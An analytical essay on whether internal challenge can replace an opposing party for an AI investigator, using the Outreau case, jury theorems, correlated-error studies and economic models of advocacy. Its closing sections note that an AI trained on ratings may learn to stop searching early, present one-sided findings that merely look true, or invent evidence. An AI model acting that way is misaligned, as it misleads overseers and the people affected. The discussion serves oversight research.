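# Can Internal Disagreement Replace an Opposing Party for a Neutral AI Investigator?

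## A neutral AI investigator and the two ways to challenge it

A neutral investigator is a person or system that looks for evidence on every side of a question and reaches a finding without representing anyone. French examining magistrates do this for serious crimes, and volunteer moderators do it for complaints in online communities. An AI system can do it too. For example, a language model with search tools can investigate who caused a warehouse fire by collecting the fire brigade's log, the wiring records and the owner's accounts, weighing them against one another and writing a finding with reasons. Nobody speaks for the owner or the insurer during the investigation.

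That makes the process cheap and quick and avoids the distortions of people arguing for their own interest, but it also excludes the people with the strongest reason to spot a mistake. Designers can restore challenge in two ways. They can build disagreement into the system or organisation itself, which is internal challenge, or they can admit an opposing party, meaning a challenger with a stake in the result, its own access to evidence, a right to be answered, and sources of error different from the investigator's. Internal challenge costs less and doesn't need anyone else's cooperation, so it matters how much of an opposing party's work it can do.

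### Who gathers the evidence

Lawyers have long argued over a version of this choice. In an inquisitorial procedure, a neutral official leads the fact-finding and weighs the evidence. In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a separate decider chooses between them. French and German courts lean towards the first model and British and American courts towards the second, according to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*. They studied Discord, a chat platform where volunteers run the communities. After interviewing five moderators and seven users, they concluded that most reporting systems there are inquisitorial. A moderator receives a complaint, collects the evidence and decides, usually without involving the accused person much. An AI investigator would probably work more like that moderator than like a court.

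No country has a pure version of either model. Cavallini and Cirillo, in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, point out that in civil (non-criminal) cases in continental Europe, only the parties can introduce facts and judges have minimal power to order specific evidence. They see the real differences in how the parties prepare a case before the hearing, how much the judge manages it, and who questions the witnesses. "Inquisitorial" and "adversarial" are therefore more useful as names for ways of dividing the work than as labels for countries.

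An official who leads the search can pursue evidence that both parties would rather leave alone, and the richer side's lawyers matter less. When each party runs its own search, the decider can avoid forming a theory until both sides have spoken. In Wang and colleagues' summary of earlier research, people tend to see adversarial procedure as fairer, while inquisitorial procedure aims more directly at the truth, though much depends on local rules in both cases. The weakness of the inquisitorial model is that the same person forms the theory and decides which evidence to look for next.

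### Tunnel vision at Outreau

Tunnel vision means fixing on one explanation early and then seeking or reading evidence so that it fits. One example is a French criminal case from Outreau, a town near Boulogne-sur-Mer. In 2001 an examining magistrate, whom the law required to look for evidence both for and against the suspects, began investigating the rape of children there. The abuse was real, and the courts eventually convicted four adults. But the magistrate came to believe in a much larger paedophile network, mostly on the word of the children, their mother and another couple. A committee of deputies reconstructed his investigation in the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête* (2006). He had brought suspects face to face with their accusers seventeen times, and in fourteen of these confrontations he questioned the accusers as a group. The mother spoke first,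 the couple mostly confirmed her account, and he then asked the suspect how three people in three different prisons could agree so well. One accused man had a large cyst on his face until an operation in October 1998, but none of the three accusers remembered it. The magistrate supplied an explanation himself by asking the mother whether the offences of 1998 had taken place after the operation, and she agreed that they had. Seventeen people went on trial in 2004, two of the guilty withdrew their accusations against others, and by December 2005 the courts had acquitted thirteen. Twelve of the thirteen had spent a total of nearly 26 years in detention, and another suspect had died in prison.

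The deputies already knew how the case had ended when they began, and hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. One notorious case also can't show how often neutral investigators go wrong. But the committee heard 221 people and had the whole 28-volume case file, so a reader can see in detail which checks existed and where each of them failed.

According to a summary by the Assemblée nationale, the committee wanted to replace the single investigating magistrate with several, a form of internal challenge. It also wanted to strengthen the opposing party through stronger adversarial rights during inquiries and guaranteed access to the file. A French law of 5 March 2007 went some way toward strengthening the opposing party. It allowed more public, contested argument in the investigation phase and made audiovisual recording standard, though the study *Présentation : Le phénomène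 Outreau* judged that the reform was running up against a strong inquisitorial tradition.

### Three designs for internal challenge

Designers of AI systems have mostly used one of three forms of internal challenge, and the warehouse fire can illustrate each.

The simplest is to use several independently prompted agents. Each works on the question without seeing the others' answers, and the system treats disagreement as a warning. For the fire, five agents with different instructions would each study the evidence and name a cause. If they disagreed, the case would go back for more work.

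A forced rival hypotheses rule requires the investigator to state and test at least one alternative explanation. For example, an agent that suspected arson would have to write down a rival explanation such as an electrical fault, list the evidence that would distinguish the two, and look for that evidence before reporting.

An internal red team is a unit inside an organisation, or a component inside a system, assigned to attack the working conclusion. Here a second agent would look for the weakest step in the draft finding of arson, and the first agent would have to repair or defend that step before the finding was released.

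All three have older human counterparts, such as the official contrarians in some police forces and intelligence services. Their appeal is that a built-in critic is always available, while many questions have no natural opponent or have one who cannot afford to take part. A built-in critic also has no reason of its own to lie. But the source of its criticism is open to doubt, because one designer picks the models, writes every prompt and usually decides what evidence the critics may see.

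### What an opposing party brings

For internal disagreement to replace an opposing party, a designer would have to supply a stake in the result, separate access to evidence, a right to be answered and a different source of error. The Outreau case illustrates each of these, sometimes because it was missing.

A challenger with a stake in the outcome keeps working long after an indifferent checker would have stopped. One of the detained men, whom the Paris court later acquitted, filed 129 requests for release after the investigation closed, about eighteen a month. An AI critic objects for as long as its instructions require and loses nothing when it stops. Guilty people also have a stake, and a party that wants to win may hide or distort evidence. Wang and colleagues list forgery as a risk of giving Discord users more control, because a user can fake a conversation by copying someone else's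 name and picture.

Separate access to evidence matters because a critic can only criticise the evidence it can see. The accusers gave only one precise date for a taxi driver's alleged offences, Mother's Day in 2000. His lawyer asked the magistrate to check that he had spent that whole day at a golf competition, and the police confirmed it. The deputies remarked that the request came from the defence, although the magistrate had a duty to look for such evidence himself. Even a sceptical second reader of the case file would have had little chance of finding the golf competition in it. An AI red team has the same limitation if it works only from the shared record, the one body of evidence that every checker in a system reads. Giving it its own search tools would change that, but would also have drawbacks.

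The taxi driver still went to trial, which is why the list includes a right to be answered. Defence lawyers repeatedly asked for the accusers to face their clients one at a time. The first magistrate refused every time, and so did his successor, who turned down a batch of these requests the day after he took up the post. In one refusal he wrote that nothing justified "new" separate confrontations, when there had been almost none. A lawyer recalled that when she and a colleague suggested separate hearings with more open questions, the magistrate replied that the idea was not silly but that he did not share it. For three years the accused had a stake and some evidence of their own, but they got nowhere until a public trial forced their accusers to answer them. Even then, the first court convicted six people whom the appeal court later cleared. In an AI system, this right would be a rule that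 no finding goes out until the investigator has replied to each objection and something other than the investigator has judged the reply.

Checkers have correlated errors when they go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and adding more of them then helps less than their number suggests. More than fifty magistrates took part in the Outreau proceedings without halting them, according to an earlier paper from the Assemblée nationale. The court that reviewed detention upheld 60 of the 67 decisions it heard for seven of the suspects. Its judges were short of time and were reading a file that the first magistrate had built. A judge who ruled on detention told the deputies that she had never seen any of the accused in person and knew the case only from the paper file. When a senior colleague suggested adding a second magistrate for a fresh view, the first magistrate answered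 that he spoke regularly with the prosecutor, who read the case the same way he did.

The Belgian police are the exception. The accusations had spread to Belgium, and the officers there wrote a deeply sceptical report, saying that the children had begun to invent things after so many interviews. The officers had no stake in the outcome, but having their own inquiry and their own sources of error was enough for them to doubt the story. Their report was in the file, but nobody had to answer it, and the second magistrate refused a defence request to question the police lieutenant who had run the inquiry in Belgium. The four features don't always occur together, then, and a designer might supply some of them without a real opponent. We need evidence to determine which of them are effective.

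### AI fact-finders already in use

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit that administers private dispute resolution, already offers a neutral AI fact-finder. It opened the service to construction disputes on 3 November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025) and has since added commercial disputes. Both parties must agree to use it, and the case must be decided on documents alone.

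According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, each party submits its position, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises these, and the parties check and correct the summaries. It then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft. So opposing parties supply the evidence and can catch a misreading of it, but only the human arbitrator checks the AI's reasoning. The association says that cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less, but these figures don't measure how often the awards are right. By March 2026 the system had not issued any awards, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

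In the same month, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator, which applies the same reasoning and analysis to only one party's submissions and returns a simulated decision for information only. Because the two products use the same AI reasoning with and without an opponent, running a batch of old disputes through both could show how often the missing party changes the result.

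### The question in testable form

Does internal challenge catch the errors that an opposing party would catch, given the same cases and budget? Courts have faced a similar question for decades. Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003) describes how to settle it by listing the objectives a procedure should serve, then running experiments to find out which procedure serves them best. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker had begun doing this by 1975.

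For an AI investigator, the experiment needs cases whose right answers the experimenters know. The investigator first works through them alone, and the experimenters record its errors. It then repeats all the cases with internal challenge, and again with an opposing party. If *I* is the set of original errors that internal challenge corrects and *O* is the set that the opposing party corrects, then |*I* ∩ *O*| / |*O*|, the share of *O* that also lies in *I*, measures how far internal challenge can replace an opposing party.

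Counting corrections alone doesn't show whether the two kinds of challenge fix the same errors. Suppose the investigator errs on 100 cases, and internal challenge and an opposing party each correct 40 of them. If 35 of those cases are the same, internal challenge makes 35/40, or 87.5 per cent, of the opposing party's corrections, and the opposing party adds little. If only 5 are the same, the share is 12.5 per cent. The two methods still look equally good on total accuracy, but internal challenge misses 35 of the 40 errors that the opposing party corrects.

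The experimenters also have to include the opposing party's own search for evidence in its budget, or the comparison will favour whichever kind of challenge used more resources. They have to count the correct findings that each kind of challenge overturns, because a persistent critic can talk an investigator out of a right answer as well as a wrong one.

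## How shared mistakes limit a panel of checkers

The promise of internal challenge comes from an old result about groups. If several fallible checkers judge the same question and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote cancels many of those mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved this in 1785, and it is now called Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right grows with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

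Suppose each checker is independently right 80 per cent of the time. All three members of a panel are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4 per cent, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five checkers the majority is right 94.2 per cent of the time, and with eleven about 98.8 per cent. On these figures, running an AI investigator that errs on one case in five eleven times and taking the majority answer would reduce its errors to about one case in 86.

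### When checkers share a mistake

Keeping the checkers apart is not enough to achieve those figures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, voters who never speak to one another can still go wrong together, because the same evidence, concepts and methods, or even the same noisy room, can influence them all. Suppose five agents investigate the warehouse fire without seeing one another's answers, but all read a fire brigade log in which an officer recorded the wrong room as the starting point. All five may reach the same wrong finding.

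A simple model shows how much shared mistakes reduce a panel's accuracy. In this model, ρ (rho) is the correlation between the checkers' errors. With probability ρ, all the checkers give the same answer, which is as accurate as a single checker's. Otherwise they err independently. At ρ = 0.5, a majority of three checkers is right 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 89.6 = 84.8 per cent of the time, which is half the improvement that independent errors would give. Eleven checkers reach 89.4 per cent. A panel of any size stays below 90 per cent, because in half the cases all its members give the same answer, and that answer is wrong a fifth of the time. For checkers with accuracy *p*, the limit is 1 − ρ(1 − *p*).

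Statisticians have a more general way to express the loss. On any one case, some share of the panel errs, and that share varies from case to case. If *n* checkers are independent, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show in a short proof. Asking how many independent checkers would produce the same variance gives the effective number of independent voters:

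*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, three checkers are worth 1.5 independent ones and eleven are worth 1.8. As *n* grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, which here is 2. Even a mild correlation sharply limits a large panel, since at ρ = 0.1 a thousand checkers are worth about ten independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found the same kind of limit for experts who each give a numerical estimate, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

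The effective number measures how much the panel's vote varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often the majority will be right. For example, suppose the members of three panels are each right 80 per cent of the time, with an error correlation of exactly 0.25 in every panel. All three panels have the same effective number, but their errors cluster in different ways.

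| How the errors cluster | Majority of three right | Majority of an unlimited panel right |
|---|---|---|
| Half the cases are easy and everyone gets them right; on the other half each checker is right 60% of the time | 82.4% | 100% |
| On a quarter of cases the checkers share one draw; on the rest they err independently | 87.2% | 95% |
| On four fifths of cases each checker is right 90% of the time; on the remaining fifth the case is misleading and each is right only 40% of the time | 84.8% | 80% |

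A large enough panel will get hard cases right as long as each checker is still more likely to be right than wrong. On misleading cases, where each checker is more likely to be wrong, adding members makes the majority less accurate. In the bottom row, where a fifth of cases are misleading, the panel does best with five members, at 85.7 per cent, and then gets worse as it grows, until an enormous panel is no better than one checker. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule that the error remaining after any amount of voting equals the probability that shared circumstances make each checker more likely to be wrong than right. So a designer needs to know both ρ and whether most of the panel goes wrong on some class of cases.

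### An early test with computer programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone built panels of AI agents. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The railway system around Gothenburg used a cautious variant in which two programs controlled the signals, and every light turned red if they disagreed. The case for such systems depended on separately written programs failing independently.

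Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Twenty-seven programs each passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

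Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, about 126 cases would have had more than one failure. The difference was far too large to be due to chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

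The students made natural mistakes about the same awkward parts of the problem. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Being taught in the same classroom doesn't explain the shared faults, since each one involved programs from both universities. The researchers didn't think the specification caused them either, because it had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

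Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 700 per million cases for one program and 40 per million for a three-program vote. Given the individual failure rates, the vote would have failed about once per million cases if the programs had failed independently. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of roughly forty.

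The experiment covered one small problem. The programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most were written by people with under a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs. Their critics, chiefly the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the shared faults. The reply cites a NASA-led study of twenty programs, which used a process close to the one Avizienis favoured and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The reply also reports that programs often failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated, in different parts of the code. A diverse panel of checkers can therefore reason differently, make different mistakes, and still go wrong on the same cases.

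According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun generating many versions of a program again, now that language models make each one cheap to produce.

### Objecting instead of voting

When checkers vote, one checker cannot outvote ten others who share a mistake. An internal red team instead raises objections for the investigator or another decider to accept or reject, so a single objector with a good argument can overturn the shared mistake.

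A challenger's net gain is the number of errors it gets the decider to correct, minus the number of right answers it persuades the decider to abandon. Suppose the investigator gets 80 of 100 cases right. The challenger finds 8 of the 20 errors, and the decider accepts 4 of those corrections. The challenger also objects to some of the 80 right answers, and the decider abandons 4 of them. The net gain is zero, so the system still gets 80 cases right despite the extra work.

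The correlation model can produce exactly these numbers. Suppose the challenger is also right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors correlate with the investigator's at ρ = 0.5. Out of 100 cases, the investigator is wrong and the challenger right in 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − ρ) = 8. Because the two are equally accurate, the investigator is right and the challenger wrong in another 8. If the challenger objects at every disagreement, the decider hears 16 objections, half of them correct. A decider who cannot tell which are correct and accepts half of them gains nothing on average.

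Let *s* be the share of sound objections that the decider accepts and *u* the share of unsound ones. For two checkers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the net gain per 100 cases is

16 × (1 − ρ) × (*s* − *u*)

A decider who accepts three quarters of the sound objections and a quarter of the unsound ones gains 4 cases at ρ = 0.5, and would gain 8 if the errors were independent. Lower correlation helps only if the decider can judge objections. An opposing party might improve both, since it can bring evidence that makes a sound objection easier to recognise. But it also has reason to contest true findings as hard as false ones, so it is very important to keep *u* low.

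An accurate investigator is harder to improve, because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. In the example, the challenger repaired 4 of 20 errors (20 per cent) and spoiled 4 of 80 right answers (5 per cent). At the same rates, if the investigator got 95 of 100 cases right, the challenger would repair one error and spoil nearly five right answers. For challenges to improve overall accuracy, the repair rate must be more than four times the damage rate when the investigator is 80 per cent accurate, and more than nineteen times when it is 95 per cent accurate. A red team that improved one system could therefore make a more accurate system worse.

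Net gain also doesn't show why a challenge failed. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a paper on AI systems that review one another's mathematics, splits unrepaired errors into those where the solver keeps the same wrong answer and those where it changes to another wrong answer. In the first case the solver has ignored the review, and in the second it has tried and failed, so the remedies differ. Requiring the investigator to answer every objection addresses only the first. According to *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a low count of spoiled answers can also mislead, because a bad reviewer looks harmless when nobody acts on its reviews.

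### Evidence that no checker has

Better voting and better objections can help a panel get more out of its evidence, but they don't add any. When every checker works from the same record, the panel is also limited by what that record contains.

*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) analyzes how shared evidence limits a jury's accuracy. Its example is a gust of wind that carries an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Adding jurors would eventually expose the accident if each had a separate, independent item of evidence, but jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence. In the model, the truth affects the jurors' votes only through this shared evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to reach the ideal reading of it, which is the one a perfect reasoner would give without knowing the truth. As the jury grows, the majority's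 chance of matching the ideal reading approaches 1, but its chance of matching the truth approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose the record misleads in one case out of ten, and each checker reads it correctly nine times out of ten. One checker is right 82 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 87.8 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven comes within 0.025 percentage points of 90 per cent. Adding more checkers, even better ones, cannot raise the panel above 90 per cent. The checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.39, even if the checkers share only the record they read. Replacing one of them with an AI model from a different company would not reduce the part of the correlation that comes from the shared record.

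Dietrich and List (2004) prove that even an arbitrarily large jury may never be able to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how strictly the court defines it.

Letting the checkers talk to one another doesn't remove the limit. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, is roughly that reworking a message cannot increase the information it contains about its source. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies this to multi-agent debate, in which several AI agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. If each round depends only on the previous round's answers, the answers can never contain more information about the evidence than they did at the start. Going back to the evidence itself can add information.

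This argument is weaker than it may sound, because a real checker rarely uses all the material it is given. *PACE* (2026) makes the same argument for agents that all receive the same prompt, but points out that a model with limited capacity can still improve by doing more computation on the same material, for example through debate. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes the practical limit, which is that agents can direct one another to details they overlooked but cannot add a missing source.

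The Outreau case had errors involving both available and missing evidence. The accusers' failure to remember a suspect's cyst came out in front of the magistrate, so an internal critic could have pressed the point, but evidence of the taxi driver's golf competition was missing until his lawyer raised it. Requiring an investigator to consider rival hypotheses can prompt it to ask where a suspect was on a given day, but this helps with missing evidence only if the investigator can act on the question and reach the evidence.

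### The size of ρ

Every result so far assumes a value for ρ, which has to be estimated by running the checkers on cases with known answers and comparing their errors. The estimate then applies only to those checkers on that kind of case. A panel tested mainly on routine questions may show a low average correlation and still fail together on the misleading questions that matter most. When errors are very rare, testing may not be enough to estimate ρ. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independent failures at the reliability such software needs, and that the other arguments for independence were too weak to make it an axiom.

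Hossain and colleagues measured average error correlations of about 0.2 to 0.6 among panels of AI judges, depending on the models and the task. If two checkers are each right 80 per cent of the time, correlations in that range mean that one could correctly dispute between 6 and 13 of the other's 20 errors in every 100 answers. The correlation can also change while a system runs. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents' errors became more correlated as the agents read one another's answers.

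An opposing party also has a ρ with the investigator, and being a separate person does not make it zero. Knight and Leveson's programmers were separate people at two universities, yet their programs failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. A defence lawyer who relies on the magistrate's file shares any errors in it. Comparing internal and external challenge therefore requires measuring the investigator's correlation with its internal critic and with a real opponent on the same cases.

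## Economic models of partisan and neutral fact-finding

The formulas for panels take each checker's accuracy as given. In economic models that compare adversarial and inquisitorial procedures, accuracy depends on how hard people search for evidence and how much of it they disclose, and both depend on what each person stands to gain.

### Paying one investigator to search both sides

Organisations often hire people to argue one side of a question even when they want the truth. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains that they do this because it is difficult to reward one person for searching both sides. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model, which the warehouse fire can illustrate.

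Suppose the decider can name arson, name an electrical fault, or call the cause undetermined. Evidence for each cause may or may not exist, independently of evidence for the other. Searching for evidence of one cause costs the searcher *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. If the searches find evidence for only one cause, the decider names it. If they find evidence for both or for neither, the decider calls the cause undetermined. Searchers cannot forge or hide evidence. The decider can see what they found but could not prove it to an outsider, so a contract can tie pay only to the decision. Pay cannot be negative.

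Suppose each search costs *K* = 1 and succeeds with probability *x* = 0.4, and a single investigator earns a bonus whenever the decider names a cause. Searching one side earns the bonus 40 per cent of the time. Searching both sides earns it when exactly one search succeeds, or 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of the time. The second search costs 1 and adds only 8 percentage points, so the investigator will make it only if the bonus is at least 1/0.08 = 12.5. Expected pay is then at least 0.48 × 12.5 = 6, three times the cost of the two searches.

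The general formula for this bonus is *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)], which grows without limit as *x* approaches one half. When *x* is one half or more, no bonus works, because the second search undoes at least as many decisive findings as it produces.

An investigator who sees the first result before deciding on the second search is even harder to motivate. After a successful first search, more evidence can only cancel the bonus, so the investigator stops. Paying more for an undetermined finding doesn't help, since the investigator could earn that pay without searching. The pay alone produces behavior that looks like tunnel vision, without any psychological bias.

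Now suppose one advocate earns a bonus if the decider names arson and another earns one if the decider names the electrical fault. An advocate who searches earns the bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 per cent of the time. An advocate who doesn't search earns nothing. A bonus of *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)], or 4.17, is therefore enough to make both advocates search.

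| Arrangement | Bonus needed | Expected total pay | Cost of the searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One investigator searches both sides | 12.50 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| Two advocates search one side each | 4.17 each | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Both arrangements produce the same evidence and the same findings, but the advocates cost a third as much.

Beniers and colleagues found a complication when searching takes time. If the arson advocate finds evidence early, the other advocate can at best make the cause undetermined, and so gives up unless the decider also pays for undetermined findings. But paying for those lets advocates earn money without searching. Having the advocates search in turn solves this, with the second advocate's contract depending on what the first one found. In the example, the second advocate would earn 2.50 either for bringing an arson finding back to undetermined or, if the first advocate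 found nothing, for establishing the electrical fault. An internal red team that attacks a draft finding works in the same order. Searching in turn either slows the decision or reduces the amount of searching.

These results assume that pay depends only on the decision. If the decider could pay 2.50 for each genuine piece of evidence, a single investigator would search both sides for an expected total of 2, the same as the advocates. But *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that depend on the information provided and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

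### What a decider learns from silence

Opposing parties may have an advantage even if nobody has to be paid to search. Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, takes the parties' information as given. Each party may or may not have evidence, and can withhold it but not falsify it. The neutral arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. Shin proves that, in this model, the parties' two pieces of biased information are strictly better than the arbitrator's one unbiased piece.

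A simplified case shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose a fire is equally likely to be arson or an accident. A neutral arbitrator finds proof of the cause 60 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses, so the arbitrator is right 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose the owner and the insurer gather the evidence instead. If the fire was an accident, the owner has proof 60 per cent of the time, and if it was arson, the insurer has proof 60 per cent of the time. The decider guesses when neither side has proof, and so is also right 80 per cent of the time.

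If the owner is instead better informed than the insurer, at 80 and 40 per cent, the average is still 60. When neither side produces proof, the decider can now find arson, because an innocent owner would probably have produced some. The decider is then right in every arson case and in 80 per cent of accidents, or 90 per cent overall. In effect, the decider has put the burden of proof on the party more likely to have it.

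Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns to an interested party's information. In the example, if the insurer's chance of having proof stays at 60 per cent, raising the owner's chance from zero to 60 per cent adds nothing to the decider's accuracy, but each further percentage point adds half a point. A neutral arbitrator's information has no such increasing returns. The simplified case produces only a tie when the parties are equally informed, while in Shin's fuller model the adversarial procedure is strictly better.

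In Kim's (2014) *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, advocates search harder than a neutral judge would, and the judge also learns from what they fail to disclose. But advocates have to communicate their evidence to a judge who did not gather it, and when that is difficult enough, a neutral judge who investigates does better.

A party's silence is informative only if that party would probably have had the evidence. If an AI red team reads only the shared record, a designer should not count its failure to object as support for a finding on matters outside that record.

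Shin warned that the result might depend on the parties being unable to lie. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, confirmed this with a model in which two fully informed opponents can misreport the facts, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. Some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which nobody would gain by changing strategy. The decider learns the truth more reliably in extreme cases than in close ones. In the equilibria Vaccari considers plausible, the decider always falls short of a fully informed decision by some fixed amount, whereas a neutral investigator with good enough evidence can come as close to one as we like. The neutral procedure can therefore be better, even though Vaccari's parties know the truth perfectly. Emons and Fluet (2009) also let parties distort evidence at a cost, and found conditions under which each procedure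 is better.

The cost of lying therefore matters a great deal, and Vaccari mentions deepfake videos as a technology that changes it. Discord conversations are easy to forge, so an AI investigator needs some way to authenticate what opposing parties submit, or it may lose the benefit of hearing both sides.

### Extreme evidence and average evidence

Parties distort the picture even without lying, because each presents the evidence that suits it best. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) treats the two procedures as statistical methods of estimating the same quantity. Under the adversarial procedure, the court's estimate depends on the difference between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence. Under the inquisitorial procedure, it is the average of a neutral sample. The parties have better information but the neutral official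 has no bias, and neither procedure is better in every case.

Suppose ten firms estimate the loss from the fire. The owner presents the highest estimate, the insurer presents the lowest, and the decider takes the midpoint. A neutral investigator averages all ten. Which method is better depends on how the estimates scatter around the true loss.

| Scatter of the ten estimates | Typical error of the average | Typical error of the midpoint |
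|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread within €50,000 of the true loss | €9,100 | €6,200 |
| Bell curve with the same standard deviation | €9,100 | €12,400 |

"Typical error" here means the standard deviation of the result. When the estimates have sharp limits, the two extremes locate the centre very well. When a few estimates can land far out, the extremes are the least reliable evidence, and those are the ones partisan selection picks. If one firm mistakenly adds €100,000 to what was already the highest estimate, the midpoint between the extremes moves by €50,000 and the average of all the estimates by only €10,000. An AI advocate that searches widely for the most favourable document has a similar weakness, because the most striking document it finds may be the one with the mistake.

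Parties also choose how to interpret the evidence. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court in which each party offers an interpretation. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does. The court's decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely, more extreme interpretation. This bias disappears as the evidence grows or as the court gets better at telling which interpretation fits. An opposing party, like a red team, depends on the decider's ability to make that judgment.

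### Unequal resources

Most of the case for opposing parties depends on both being able to afford an investigation. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But each party's wealth limits what it can spend, so the level of justice may be inefficiently low and very unequal. The inquisitorial procedure may still be the better choice because the state controls all spending on investigation.

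Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler (2025), in *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems*, similarly conclude that the adversarial system produces better settlements when the parties are evenly matched. When the imbalance is more than moderate, the inquisitorial system does better, because its judge has more power to limit the bias in what the stronger party presents. A small warehouse owner facing a large insurer might therefore be better off with a neutral investigator than with a formal right to oppose the insurer.

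### Rewards without wages

An AI system earns no wage, but some features of its design can serve the same function as pay. Training rewards strengthen the behaviour that earned them. A search budget limits the number of queries, so each one leaves fewer to use elsewhere. A stopping rule determines whether the system looks further once it has a plausible answer.

Training an AI investigator on human ratings can recreate Dewatripont and Tirole's problem. If raters prefer findings that name a cause, the investigator is rewarded less for reporting that the evidence points both ways. It may learn to stop searching once it finds good evidence of arson, as the investigator in the example did.

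Other assumptions of the model fit AI systems less well. Software can record every query and document, so a designer can reward an AI system for the evidence it finds, which Dewatripont and Tirole's decider could not do. Language models also sometimes invent evidence, which the economic model rules out, so the designer needs to check that evidence is real and relevant before rewarding it.

Rewarding the finding itself is harder. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that an AI system could serve as a neutral magistrate only if its training rewarded it directly for seeking the truth, and that nobody knows how to do this on questions the overseer cannot answer. On such questions, the overseer can only reward findings that look true, which may include one-sided findings that leave out awkward evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore favour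 training by debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and each is rewarded for persuading a judge. The overseer can see who won without knowing the answer. They hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully, so that honest arguments tend to win.

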